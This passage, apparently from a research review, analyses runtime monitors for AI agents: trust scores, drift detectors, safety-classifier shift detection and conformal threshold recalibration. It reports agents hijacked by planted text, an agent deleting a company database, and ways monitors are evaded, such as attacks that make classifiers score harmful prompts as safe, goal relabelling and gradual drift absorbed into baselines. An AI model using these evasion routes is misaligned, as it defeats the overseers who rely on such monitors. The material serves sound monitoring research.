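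Without recovery, four requests for unapproved tools would lower trust to 38, which KYA labels risky, and twelve would lower it to 14, which it labels blocked. Quadri reports the same counts as results of a simulated attack. These counts follow from the starting score and the size of the deduction, so they confirm that the software calculates the score correctly, but not that four requests is a sensible threshold for labelling an agent risky.

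Another framework, Governance-as-a-Service by Gaurav, Heikkonen and Chaudhary (2025), also scores trust at runtime, according to Quadri.

KYA does not use the runtime score to decide whether to block an action, because Quadri wants to avoid a loop in which past misbehaviour causes the system to block legitimate work. The agent with 50 forbidden requests moves up the list for human review, but its next request goes through the same checks as its first. The score reflects only the misbehaviour that those checks detect. It would not change if an agent used a permitted tool to do harm that no policy covered, as with the empty files in the QuadSentinel example.

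### Allowing an action only with a margin

Marín and Chaudhary want risk estimates to affect each decision directly. RiskGate's rule is to allow an action only if

S ≥ U + SB + RG + ε

S is the agent's observed capacity to act correctly. The next three terms together estimate the risk that is invisible when the system looks at one action alone, and ε is a safety margin. The terms are:

- **Uncertainty (U)** is the risk that the agent's behaviour has moved away from its baseline. RiskGate estimates this with a divergence measure, a number for how much two patterns of behaviour differ.
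- **Structural bias (SB)** is the risk that the governance system treats groups of people differently. An example would be blocking far more loan applications from one group than from everyone else.
- **Reality gap (RG)** is the risk that an action looks harmless alone but not as part of a sequence, as with the five transfers of $4,800.

Marín and Chaudhary describe the rule as a design principle, and RiskGate does not compute this sum. The terms would be hard to add because they have different units. RiskGate measures uncertainty in bits and bias as a difference between two percentages, while the check for suspicious sequences gives a yes or no. RiskGate instead runs separate checks for drift and suspicious sequences, and any check that fails can block the action.

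RiskGate estimates an agent's capacity mainly from how well an action fits the agent's normal pattern, so the estimate reflects how common the action is more than whether the agent performs it correctly. In one example, an agent has made 70 balance checks, 20 transfers and 10 account changes, which gives transfers a reference share of about 0.20. Taken literally, this method would also put the agent's capacity for any transfer at about 0.20, although transfers are a normal part of its job. A second, slower evaluator in RiskGate does score the quality of the agent's output.

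To summarise the state of the system, Marín and Chaudhary define a Viability Index from −1 to +1. It combines the remaining margins on three limits. If the limit on the difference in block rates between groups is 0.25 and the current difference is 0.156, the margin is (0.25 − 0.156)/0.25, or 0.376. A margin of 1 means that there is no sign of a problem, 0 means that the system has reached the limit, and a negative margin means that it has passed the limit. The index is a weighted average:

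VI = 0.5 × drift margin + 0.3 × fairness margin + 0.2 × stability margin

The stability margin concerns RiskGate's own method for choosing alarm thresholds, so the index partly measures how well the monitor itself is working. With a drift margin of 0.960, a fairness margin of 0.376 and a stability margin of 0.833, the index is 0.76.

The index excludes the reality gap because a suspicious sequence appears suddenly, once enough steps have happened. In the paper's example of five transfers, the index stays at about 0.91 throughout, and a separate rule blocks the fifth transfer. That rule applies to three or more transfers to one destination that are each below $5,000 but total at least $5,000. The first three transfers already meet these conditions, so it is unclear why the rule blocks only the fifth, by which time $19,200 has gone.

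Because the index is an average, it can also stay at or above zero when one limit is badly breached. If the drift and stability margins are both 1, even the worst possible fairness margin, −1, gives an index of 0.4. The worst possible drift margin, with the other two at 1, gives an index of exactly 0. RiskGate compensates by also classifying the system according to its worst margin, which is probably the more useful number for telling whether something is wrong.

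### Predicting when a limit will be crossed

RiskGate also estimates how long the system has before the index reaches zero. It fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index and, if the line slopes down, extends it to zero:

time left = −VI / slope

Marín and Chaudhary demonstrate this with an agent that screens loan applications. The block rate for a minority group rises slowly from 12 per cent, while the rate for everyone else stays at 12 per cent. After 300 applications, the index is 0.76 and is falling by about 0.000624 per application. It is estimated to reach zero after 1,219 more applications. But the system would cross the fairness limit after about 181 more, while the index was still well above zero.

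The paper calls the estimate conservative because the index reaches zero no earlier than the first limit is crossed, but this means a warning based on it can come too late. A company that relied on the estimate would expect to have more than six times as long as it really had. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that the estimate puts the crossing too far in the future when only one margin is deteriorating, and suggest a separate prediction for each limit. This works well with the figures in their example, where the fairness margin is 0.376 and falls by 0.00208 per application, so the limit is reached after about 181 applications.

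In the example, the system intervenes after 300 applications because the difference in block rates has passed a separate target set by the company, not because of the prediction. A straight line can also fail if deterioration speeds up, so RiskGate compares it with a curve and warns if the curve fits much better.

All these figures come from applying the equations to invented data. Marín and Chaudhary leave empirical evaluation to later work and report no detection rates or false-positive rates. They do assess RiskGate on paper against eleven agent failures that other researchers documented in a live laboratory, and judge that it would cover two well, eight partially and one poorly.

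### Do the scores mean anything as probabilities?

None of these scores yet measures how likely an agent is to cause harm. A KYA score of 72 does not mean a 72 per cent chance of an incident, and an Agency-Risk Index of 0.47 is just a share of the available points. This might be acceptable if a company only wants to decide which agents to review first, because the scores then only need to rank agents roughly correctly. But a risk budget like the one Kaptein and colleagues propose requires probabilities.

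The weights come mostly from the designers' judgement. Quadri drew KYA's weights from published guidance, attacks staged by the developers and expert opinion, and says nobody has calibrated them against real incidents. Wang and colleagues chose equal weights on principle. Marín and Chaudhary give no derivation for the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in their index, and say experts must adjust RiskGate's settings for each use.

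The scores can also count the same evidence more than once. In one of Quadri's examples, a loan application contains hidden instructions, and an agent responds by trying to export applicants' data with an unapproved tool. This single attempt sets off three signals, one for the refused tool, one for the policy violation and one for the request outside the approved list. If each signal has weight w, the runtime score would rise by 3w, the same as for three attempts that each set off one signal. KYA could avoid this by grouping signals from the same attempt and counting only the most serious.

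RiskGate's separate checks are less vulnerable to this problem because two checks that respond to the same evidence still produce only one block. But each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

Quadri offers some evidence that KYA's signals respond to attacks. In a 24-hour test on 40 agents, the signals clustered at the times of the attacks. In another test, KYA blocked or flagged 89 per cent of 1,200 attack prompts from two standard testing tools. Neither test shows whether an agent with a score of 80 is more dangerous than one with a score of 60. Quadri also used public reports to reconstruct and score an autonomous agent that deleted a database at the software company Replit in July 2025. KYA gave it a score of 91, which is rated critical. Because the reconstruction was made after the incident, Quadri describes the result as a check on the weights, not as evidence that KYA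 would have predicted the incident.

A proper validation would record scores first and count incidents later. For example, a company could score every agent at the start of each week, freeze the scoring weights, and have investigators who do not know the scores decide which agents caused harm that week. If the scores rank agents correctly, those with higher scores should cause harm more often. To turn a score into a probability, the company would measure how often agents in each score range caused harm and test those rates on new weeks. It should also check whether the full score predicts harm better than a simple measure, such as the number of blocked requests.

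This would take a lot of data because serious incidents are hopefully rare. If one agent in 1,000 causes harm in a given week, a company that observes 1,000 agents for a week has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no harm. Blocked requests also can't be used as the outcome, because they already contribute to the score.

Acting on a risk score makes it harder to judge how accurate the score is. Staff who watch high-scoring agents more closely may prevent incidents that the score correctly predicted, which makes it look less accurate than it is. They may also find more of the incidents that do happen among those agents, which has the opposite effect. A company could reduce the second problem by investigating a random sample of agents equally thoroughly, whatever their scores.

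### What published weights are good for

Quadri defends uncalibrated weights by arguing that people can at least inspect and adjust them. KYA's code is public, and the software records how many points each factor contributed to a static score. An auditor can ask why the absence of human oversight adds 30 points, the same as access to health records. This would be much harder if a language model simply judged an agent to be "high risk".

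Customers can raise a weight above KYA's default but cannot lower it below that, so a careless or compromised customer account cannot weaken the scores. But if a default is too high for some harmless use, it will stay too high unless the platform's own administrators lower it.

Public weights let an auditor find errors in a score. Quadri gives a bank's risk-review agent a static score of 77 in two places but describes the agent differently each time. In the first description, the agent works without human oversight. Its listed contributions add up to 73 points, including the 5 that every agent gets, and the multiplier of 1.25 raises this to 91, which would make the agent critical instead of high. In the second description, the agent has partial human oversight, and the total is much closer to 77. A company would still need incident data to know whether agents that score 91 are more dangerous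 than those that score 77.

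## How can a gradual change in an agent's behaviour be detected?

An agent's behaviour can change gradually without any single action breaking a rule or looking unusual. To detect this, monitoring software compares the agent's recent actions with its baseline and raises an alarm when the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. The recent actions normally come from a sliding window, which holds a fixed number of the latest actions and drops the oldest when a new one is added.

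### Measuring the difference

Suppose that 70 per cent of the reporting agent's past actions were reads, 20 per cent were writes and 10 per cent were sends. In the latest window, the shares are 50, 20 and 30 per cent. RiskGate measures the difference between these two sets of shares with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(new, old) = Σ new × ln(new / old)

where Σ is the sum over the types of action. For the reporting agent:

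KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.16

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. RiskGate uses base-2 logarithms, which give 0.23 bits for the same change. Two identical sets of shares have a divergence of 0.

The KL divergence becomes infinite if the agent does something that never appears in its baseline, because the formula then divides by zero. RiskGate avoids this by giving every type of action a starting count before it calculates the baseline. MI9 uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which avoids the problem by comparing both sets of shares with their average. In the example, the average is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

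JS = ½ × KL(new, average) + ½ × KL(old, average) ≈ ½ × 0.030 + ½ × 0.039 ≈ 0.035 nats

The JS divergence is the same in both directions and can't exceed 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

Neither number shows whether the change is harmful. The share of sends would rise whether more managers had asked for copies of the report or the agent had begun to email customer records to a stranger. The divergence could stay at zero during a leak if the agent sent its usual number of emails but to a new address. Separate counts for emails inside and outside the company would reveal that leak, but finer categories need more data because each one contains fewer actions.

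### Telling drift from chance

Even an agent that has not changed will rarely reproduce its baseline shares exactly. RiskGate therefore simulates 5,000 windows of actions drawn at random from the baseline, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them exceed it. For the reporting agent, with a window of 200 actions and a chosen share of 0.5 per cent, a standard approximation gives a threshold of about 0.04 bits, far below the change of 0.23 bits. With a window of 20 actions, the threshold would be nearly 0.4 bits, and the same change would not raise an alarm.

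A longer window can therefore reveal smaller changes, but it takes longer to fill with new behaviour. If the reporting agent makes ten tool calls for each quarterly report, a window of 200 calls covers five years. A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but also more false alarms.

RiskGate monitors transaction outcomes, with a window of 300, and tool calls, with a window of 200, as separate channels. Marín and Chaudhary chose this design so that an attacker who makes one channel look normal cannot hide a change in the other. But if each channel had a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and the two were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 2 per cent. RiskGate therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the target false-alarm rate by the number of channels. Each channel gets 0.5 per cent, so the combined rate is at most 1 per cent even if the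 channels are related. This makes each channel slightly less sensitive.

The 1 per cent chance of a false alarm applies to a single check. Over 100 checks on non-overlapping windows, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach about 63 per cent. A company that monitors continuously should set its threshold based on the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

### A baseline for each goal

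An agent's behaviour can also change because its work has changed. Suppose the reporting agent spends half its time answering customers, and that 40 per cent of its actions in that job are reads, 10 per cent writes and 50 per cent sends. A single baseline for both jobs would have shares of 55, 15 and 30 per cent. In a week when the agent only writes reports, its normal behaviour would have a JS divergence of 0.032 nats from this baseline, almost as large as the real change in the earlier example. If its reporting then drifted to 50, 20 and 30 per cent, the divergence would fall to 0.002. A monitor using the combined baseline would therefore raise a false alarm over normal reporting and miss the drift.

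This is why MI9 keeps a baseline for each goal, recording how often different events occur and tools are used, and in what order. It compares new behaviour with this baseline using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. For measurements such as response time, it uses the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks old and new values together and checks whether the new ones tend to rank higher or lower. MI9 sets its thresholds according to how much the agent's behaviour has varied in the past.

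A new goal has no history, so MI9 uses the baseline of a similar goal where it can. Otherwise it starts with conservative thresholds and refines them as data accumulates. For groups of transactions or tool calls with little history, RiskGate similarly combines the group's own record with the record for all groups. For tool calls, it gives the two records equal weight once the group has 300 observations.

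If each goal has its own baseline, an agent might avoid an alarm by declaring a goal that fits its changed behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore want MI9 to check a declared change of goal against the agent's behaviour and the outside context before it adopts a new baseline. Drift in MI9 prompts closer attention but does not itself count as a violation. Wang and colleagues evaluated MI9 as a whole, so there is no separate detection rate for its drift detector.

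### The Agent Stability Index

Action counts say little about the quality of an agent's answers or how well several agents work together. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines twelve measures:

| Category | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; stability of reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
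| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of tool calls; values passed to tools |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement; messages needed to hand over a task; adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of output; new types of error; rate of human intervention |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The index averages the three measures in each category and then applies the weights, so each measure of response consistency counts for 0.10 of the total and each measure of behavioural boundaries for about 0.07. The baseline is the first 20 interactions of a workflow. The system calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift if it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

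Rath simulated 847 workflows in business automation, finance and compliance. Drift began after a median of 73 interactions, and the middle half of onsets fell between 52 and 114. Task success was 87.3 per cent in stable systems and 50.6 per cent in drifting ones, a relative fall of 42 per cent.

The two headline results use different definitions of drift. Onset is when the index fell below 0.85, but the comparison of task success uses systems below 0.70, so the paper doesn't show that task success falls by 42 per cent after 73 interactions. Some of the other differences between stable and drifting systems are partly built into the index. For example, drifting systems needed 0.98 human interventions per task, compared with 0.31 for stable systems, but human intervention is one of the twelve measures that determine which systems count as drifting.

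The larger limitation is that Rath simulated drift and did not observe it in real agents. The simulated systems had the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Rath calls the effects on performance projections. A simulation like this can show that software can calculate the index and that the index falls under the assumed kinds of change. It is also a good way to compare detectors, since the modeller knows when the change began. However, how often and how quickly the simulated agents drift depends on the modeller's assumptions, so those results cannot establish the frequency or speed of drift in real agents.

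Later work has given the figures more weight than this. Marín and Chaudhary mention the simulation, but they label the figures "observed data" and use them to support a claim that agents without adaptive governance cross a safety limit within hundreds of operations.

Rath also simulated ways to reduce drift. The most effective single method was adding examples from the baseline period to the agent's prompt. With this method, the index was 0.86 after 200 interactions, compared with 0.67 without a countermeasure. But the index is higher when behaviour is closer to the baseline, so copying baseline examples would probably raise it even if the agent's work did not improve.

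### Detection tests on safety classifiers

Better measurements of detection delay and false alarms exist for safety classifiers, which score how likely a prompt is to be unsafe. These classifiers are simpler than agents, but monitoring software may depend on them, and their scores can become unreliable after a distribution shift, when prompts differ from those used for calibration. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested how quickly a monitor detects such a shift from the scores alone.

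The main test used four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions, for a total of 800 runs. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, then switched to 300 mostly harmful prompts from a different collection. The five collections contained rephrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (a form of English spoken in Singapore), harmful passages inside long conversations, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules), and prompts with endings optimised to fool a classifier.

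The detector used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 90 per cent of the reference scores were at or below 0.1 but only 60 per cent of recent scores were, the statistic would be at least 0.30. The reference scores were the first 100 or 200 of each run and stayed fixed. To set the threshold, Leong recorded the highest KS value in each of 50 harmless streams and took the 97th percentile of those values. Unlike a threshold for one window, this accounts for repeated checks over a stream of the same length.

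The detector raised an alarm in all 800 runs. In 694 of them, or 86.8 per cent, the alarm came after the shift began and a matching harmless stream raised none. In the other 106, the detector had either given an alarm too early or also given one on the harmless stream. Delays varied with both the classifier and the shift:

| Classifier | Shortest average delay, in prompts | Longest average delay, in prompts | Harmless streams with a false alarm |
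|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 23.5 (jailbreaks) | 36.5 (optimised endings) | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 24.8 (jailbreaks) | 34.6 (rephrased prompts) | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.9 (optimised endings) | 93.9 (Singlish) | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 27.6 (jailbreaks) | 85.6 (rephrased prompts) | 8.0% |

The rates in the last column, such as 9.5 per cent, are shares of whole 500-prompt streams, not of individual harmless prompts. They may be too low, because some of the harmless prompts were also used to set the thresholds. The shorter window detected shifts about seven prompts sooner in matched runs, but produced slightly more false alarms.

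The shifts were also large and sudden, from harmless to mostly harmful prompts, which should make them easier to notice than a slow change in an agent's work. In a smaller test with DeBERTa and rephrased prompts, Leong introduced the shift gradually. The average delay before detection was 94 prompts when the shift was spread over 50 prompts and 210 when it was spread over 200, compared with about 28 for a sudden shift. One of the ten shifts spread over 200 prompts was missed.

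Small but persistent changes are harder still. In a simulation, the KS detector needed at least 20 per cent of the new prompts to be shifted before it found the change in 80 per cent of streams. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, could do so when only 4 per cent were shifted, although it needed about 930 prompts. CUSUM adds up small deviations from the expected score:

total = max(0, previous total + deviation − 0.5)

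The deviation is measured in standard deviations. If scores rise by an average of 0.7 standard deviations, the total grows by about 0.2 per prompt after the subtraction and reaches 10 after roughly 50 prompts. If nothing has changed, the subtraction keeps the total close to zero.

This advantage may not hold with real traffic. Harmless requests for code, stories and ordinary conversation have slightly different score distributions. When Leong mixed them, the KS detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 per cent. Setting the threshold using representative traffic lowered it to 2.6 per cent. For CUSUM, one run of the experiment gave false alarms on almost every stream, while another showed almost no change, and this discrepancy remains unexplained.

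The detector can also miss an important shift. Leong collected 22 attacks that made DeBERTa score harmful prompts as safe. The monitor of DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because a successful attack produced the same low scores as a harmless prompt. An alarm also does not mean that a classifier has become less accurate; the main test did not measure accuracy.

### The Drift Bounds Theorem

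A mathematical model could in principle predict how far an agent will drift, instead of waiting for an alarm. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, proposes such a model, and Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, restate it. A contract here is a set of rules for an agent, together with corrective actions for some violations. The drift score, D, combines violations with changes in the mix of actions:

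D = 0.6 × weighted share of rules broken + 0.4 × JS divergence in bits

The reporting agent's change has a JS divergence of 0.05 bits. If the agent also breaks 5 per cent of its rules by weight, its drift score is 0.05. Because the score includes broken rules, it gives some indication of whether a change is bad, which JS divergence alone does not.

The Drift Bounds Theorem assumes that this score follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard model of a quantity that random disturbances push around while a steady force pulls it back:

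dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

The constant α is the agent's natural drift rate, and γ is the strength of recovery under the contract. The pull back becomes stronger as the score rises. The last term adds random noise of size σ. All three constants must be positive and fixed over time. The starting score must have a finite mean square and be independent of the later noise.

Under these assumptions, the score settles into a normal distribution with mean α/γ and variance σ²/(2γ). For any positive margin η, the long-run probability of a much higher score has a limit:

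P(D > α/γ + η) ≤ exp(−γη²/σ²)

If α is 0.02 per hour, γ is 0.2 per hour and σ is 0.05, the average score settles at 0.1, and the chance that the score exceeds 0.3 at a given moment is at most about 4 per cent. The effect of the starting score fades exponentially. Stronger recovery (a larger γ) lowers the average and makes the score settle faster.

The model fits poorly in some respects. A drift score can't be negative, but with these numbers the normal distribution puts it below zero about 10 per cent of the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this part of the distribution negligible, but it is negligible only if the average is large compared with the noise. They also present γ > α as the design criterion, because it keeps the expected score below 1. But the score can't exceed 1 anyway, and an agent with an average of 0.9 would meet the criterion. A company would do better to choose an acceptable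 average, such as 0.1, and check whether recovery is strong enough to achieve it.

The assumption of constant rates matters most in practice. A model update could change α suddenly, and an attacker's pressure on an agent may not behave like random noise. The theorem would then give no bound on the new behaviour until someone re-estimated the constants. The second paper's main experiment, which covers 18,000 tasks, examines whether two agents fail together, so it does not test this equation.

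### When bad behaviour becomes the baseline

All these methods depend on a baseline that represents acceptable behaviour. Companies may want to update it automatically because an agent's legitimate work changes, but automatic updates can gradually add bad behaviour to the baseline.

Suppose sends rise from 10 to 30 per cent of the reporting agent's actions, by one percentage point a week, while reads fall by the same amount. If the software compares each week only with the one before, the first change has a KL divergence of about 0.0008 bits. This is around a fiftieth of the approximate threshold for a window of 200 actions, and the later weekly changes are smaller. The share of sends triples in 20 weeks without an alarm, apart from any due to chance. If the software instead compared each week with the original baseline, the drift would cross the threshold in about the eighth week.

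A fixed reference set prevents this absorption. Bhardwaj and colleagues take their reference set from a session in which the agent complied with its contract, and Leong freezes the reference scores before monitoring begins. But a fixed reference becomes outdated, so harmless changes in an agent's work can cause repeated alarms. Leong recommends a rolling reference for long deployments in which harmless traffic changes over time, but this brings back the risk of absorption.

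A company could keep both a rolling baseline, to show sudden changes, and a fixed one, to show how far the agent had moved in total. Staff would replace the fixed baseline only after they had examined the new behaviour and found it acceptable. They would have to make that judgement in any case, because the divergence doesn't show whether a change is acceptable.

The fixed reference must also be free of compromised behaviour and large enough to cover the agent's normal behaviour. If an attacker has compromised an agent from the start, a baseline frozen from its first actions will treat the compromised behaviour as normal. A baseline of 20 interactions, as in the Agent Stability Index, can miss some normal behaviour. An action that normally occurs in 10 per cent of interactions would be missing from about 12 per cent of such baselines.

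The number of reference scores can greatly affect how well a detector performs. Leong reported that another detector was better than KS at noticing weak shifts, but that detector had used 500 reference scores and KS only 100. When KS was also given 500, it detected a gradual shift affecting 30 per cent of prompts in all ten streams, compared with four of the ten before, and Leong withdrew the claim.

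## How are alarm thresholds recalibrated as conditions change?

A drift detector can show that an agent's behaviour or inputs have changed, but someone still has to decide where to set the thresholds. Most recent proposals for recalibration use conformal calibration, a statistical method that sets a threshold from the ranking of past scores. An adaptive version moves the threshold after each new case. Both versions require information about whether earlier decisions were right, which is often unavailable when a monitor blocks actions.

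### Setting a threshold from past cases

*Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes open-source software that keeps agents within a budget. Before each step, the software forecasts how many tokens the step will use and adds a safety margin. It allows the step only if the total fits within the remaining budget.

Conformal calibration is one way to choose the margin. Suppose the reporting agent has taken 99 steps, the software has recorded by how much each one exceeded its forecast, and the 90th smallest excess is 1,200 tokens. If the next step is comparable to the earlier ones, its excess is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Ten of those places are above the 90th value, so a margin of 1,200 tokens has an error rate of at most 10 per cent.

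In general, with m past cases and a target error rate of α, the margin is the value at position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The lowest error rate a company can target is therefore 1/(m + 1), which is 1 per cent with 99 cases and 5 per cent with 19.

The conformal method does not assume that forecast errors follow a normal distribution. Besanson tested it on 42,028 chatbot replies from a public collection of conversations. With a margin based on the normal distribution, the real cost should have stayed within the forecast plus the margin for 95 per cent of replies, but it did so for only about 92 per cent. With the conformal margin, the share of replies covered was within half a percentage point of the target at every level tested. Green SARC still uses the normal margin by default, so users have to switch on the conformal one.

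The promised error rate applies to all proposed steps, so the rate among allowed steps can be higher. Suppose an agent proposes 100 steps and 10 of them would exceed their bounds. If the software allows only 40 steps, including all 10 of these, a quarter of the allowed steps exceed their bounds. This is plausible because a step whose forecast is too low is more likely to fit the budget.

### When new cases differ from old ones

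The ranking argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that the order of the old and new cases carries no information, so the new case could just as easily have been any of the old ones. A model update, a new tool or a new type of task can break this condition, and so can other agents that change the agent's inputs.

Besanson tested one such distribution shift by calibrating the threshold on short conversations and applying it to long ones. The target was 90 per cent coverage, but the fixed threshold covered 98.8 per cent. The margin was too large, so the software would have refused steps that were within the agent's budget. A shift in the other direction would have made the margin too small and let the agent exceed its budget.

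An attacker can cause a shift deliberately. In a small simulation, Besanson used prompts that made replies eight times as long as normal. The software allowed every one, and the actual cost was 3.8 times the bound it had calculated. An audit log would reveal the overspending only after the company had paid.

Green SARC governs cost rather than harm. An email that leaks the customer database may use very few tokens, and Besanson says that a cheap agent can be unsafe. The cost experiments are still useful for studying recalibration because the true cost of a step is easy to get from the bill once the step has run.

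### Adjusting the level after each case

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, keeps the ranking method but changes the error level that it uses:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target error rate, α(t) is the level in use at step t, and γ sets how quickly the level changes. The value of err(t) is 1 if the real result exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise.

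With a target of 0.10 and γ = 0.02, one error changes the level from 0.100 to

0.100 + 0.02 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.082

The software now uses the 91.8th percentile of past scores instead of the 90th, which gives a larger margin. Each correct case raises the level by 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.002, so nine correct cases restore it to 0.100. The level is therefore stable when one case in ten is an error. In Besanson's shift test, this rule with γ = 0.02 brought coverage back from 98.8 to 90.0 per cent.

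Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, state the guarantee behind the rule. After T steps, the difference between the average error rate and the target is at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + γ) / (γT)

This holds without exchangeability, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Adding up all the updates gives

average error − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT)

The level can't move far from where it started. If it falls to 0 or below, the threshold becomes infinite, so no error can occur and the level rises again. If it reaches 1 or more, every case counts as an error and the level falls. The numerator of the fraction therefore stays small while the denominator grows with T.

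With a target of 0.10 and γ = 0.02, the bound is 46/T. This is 46 percentage points after 100 steps, which is too loose to be useful, but it falls to 4.6 points after 1,000 steps and about half a point after 10,000. A larger γ would tighten the bound sooner but make the threshold less stable. With γ = 0.10, the bound would be 1 point after 1,000 steps, but a single error would cut the level from 0.10 to 0.01.

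The guarantee applies to the long-run average, not to each action. An agent could meet a 10 per cent target by staying within its bounds on 900 routine steps and exceeding them on the 100 most expensive ones. Companies that want the guarantee to hold for a particular kind of action must calibrate for it separately.

Cao and Bansal apply the rule to robots, where software predicts what will happen next and overrides unsafe movements. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. As its predictions became less accurate, the software widened its safety margin and steered the car away from an obstacle that it hit under the comparison methods. One of those methods relied on disagreement among several predictions, but the predictions still agreed when all of them were wrong. The adaptive rule worked because the robot could check its prediction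 against a camera image at every step, whereas an agent that sends an email may get no observation to compare with its prediction.

### A separate limit for each kind of argument

A single threshold can also meet its overall target while failing on the most dangerous part of an action. A tool call that sends an email, for example, might have arguments for the recipient, body and attachment. Text from a web page may legitimately influence the body, but it should not determine the recipient.

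Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* how averaging hides this problem. In their data, about 12 per cent of arguments were targets, such as recipients or payment accounts. If a company allows violations in 1 per cent of all arguments and every violation affects a target, about 8 per cent of targets can be wrong without breaking the limit.

They therefore give each role, such as target, credential, command or content, its own limit and threshold. A detector scores each argument by how much more it resembles untrusted text than the user's own request. The software allows the argument if the score is at or below the threshold for its role. To set this threshold, it takes n past arguments with the same role and finds the highest threshold at which

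(violations allowed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

With 199 past recipients and a limit of 2 per cent, the threshold may let through at most three of the recorded violations. Rare roles are a problem here too, as each calibration set contained only 0 to 22 credentials, too few for a limit of 1 per cent. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, so the guarantee applies to the three roles combined and not to credentials alone.

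The main test of new conditions used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to hijack agents. It has four sets of tools, for banking, office work, Slack and travel. Rahman and colleagues calibrated on three sets and tested on the fourth, for each of six language models. This gave 24 conditions, with a limit of 2 per cent on violated targets. All thresholds stayed frozen:

| Threshold | Conditions within the limit | Highest rate of violated targets | Harmless arguments blocked or changed |
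|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 14 of 24 | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| One conformal threshold for the whole call | 12 of 24 | 5.0% | 38.6% |
| One fixed threshold per role | 19 of 24 | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| One conformal threshold per role | 24 of 24 | 1.5% | 42.2% |

Rahman and colleagues' method, in the last row, was the only one to meet the limit every time (24 out of 24), but it also interfered with more than two in five harmless arguments. Some of its success may therefore come from being strict in general, although the conformal threshold for the whole call was almost as intrusive and did much worse. The method's mathematical guarantee does not extend to new tools, so its perfect score is an experimental result.

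Rahman and colleagues tested recalibration separately, on eight changes of model or type of attack. Frozen thresholds for each role met the limit in all of these tests. After recalibration on labelled examples from the new conditions, the conformal version met it in 97.5 per cent of tests and the fixed version in 89.4 per cent. Compliance fell, probably because the frozen thresholds were stricter than the new conditions required, but the conformal version regained a guarantee that applied to those conditions.

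Recalibration mattered more when attackers stopped using text that the detector could match word for word. The chance that the detector ranked a violated target above a clean one fell from 76 to 39 per cent, worse than a guess. With a single frozen threshold, attackers then succeeded in changing 4.8 per cent of all targets on average and 60 per cent in the worst case. The recalibrated thresholds for each role kept the average at 0.04 per cent, but only by blocking or changing 84 per cent of harmless arguments. A new threshold can't restore information that the detector has lost, so the software met its limit by refusing nearly everything. (The comparison also changes two things at once, since the frozen system had one threshold for all roles.)

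The limit is also too lenient when attacks are rare, because Rahman and colleagues count violations as a share of all targets. In their data, between 85 and 94 per cent of targets were under attack. If attackers reached only one target in 1,000 at a real company, a monitor that let every attack through would have a violation rate of at most 0.1 per cent, well within the 2 per cent limit. The paper's remedy is to calibrate only on attacked arguments, so that the limit applies to the share of attacks that succeed.

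All these results come from recorded runs, so the agents could not respond to a block by trying something else.

### The missing answers

The adaptive rule needs a value for err(t) after every case, but when a monitor blocks an action, nobody finds out whether it would have been harmful. Suppose a monitor stops 20 emails in a week. If the software counts all 20 as leaks, it won't loosen the threshold, however many were harmless. If it counts all 20 as false alarms, it will loosen the threshold until real leaks get through.

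A live system wouldn't learn how harmful a refused step would have been. Besanson's experiment avoided this problem because the recorded conversations showed how harmful every reply was, including those the software would have refused. In a live system, the harm from allowed steps can also be unknown, since a company may discover a leak months later or never.

A person can supply the missing answer by examining the case, but can't do this for every action. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies how few checks are enough. In its setting, the software either decides a case itself and gets no feedback on whether it was right, or passes the case to an expert and receives the answer. This setting suits an agent whose actions can wait for review.

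The software's decision is a set of possible labels. In the safety test, a classifier gives each prompt a probability for "safe" and for each of 13 kinds of risk. The set includes every label whose probability is within a threshold of the highest. If "safe" has 0.50, one kind of risk has 0.35 and all the others are below 0.10, a threshold of 0.2 gives a set containing "safe" and that risk. A higher threshold lets in more labels, which makes the set more likely to contain the right one but less informative.

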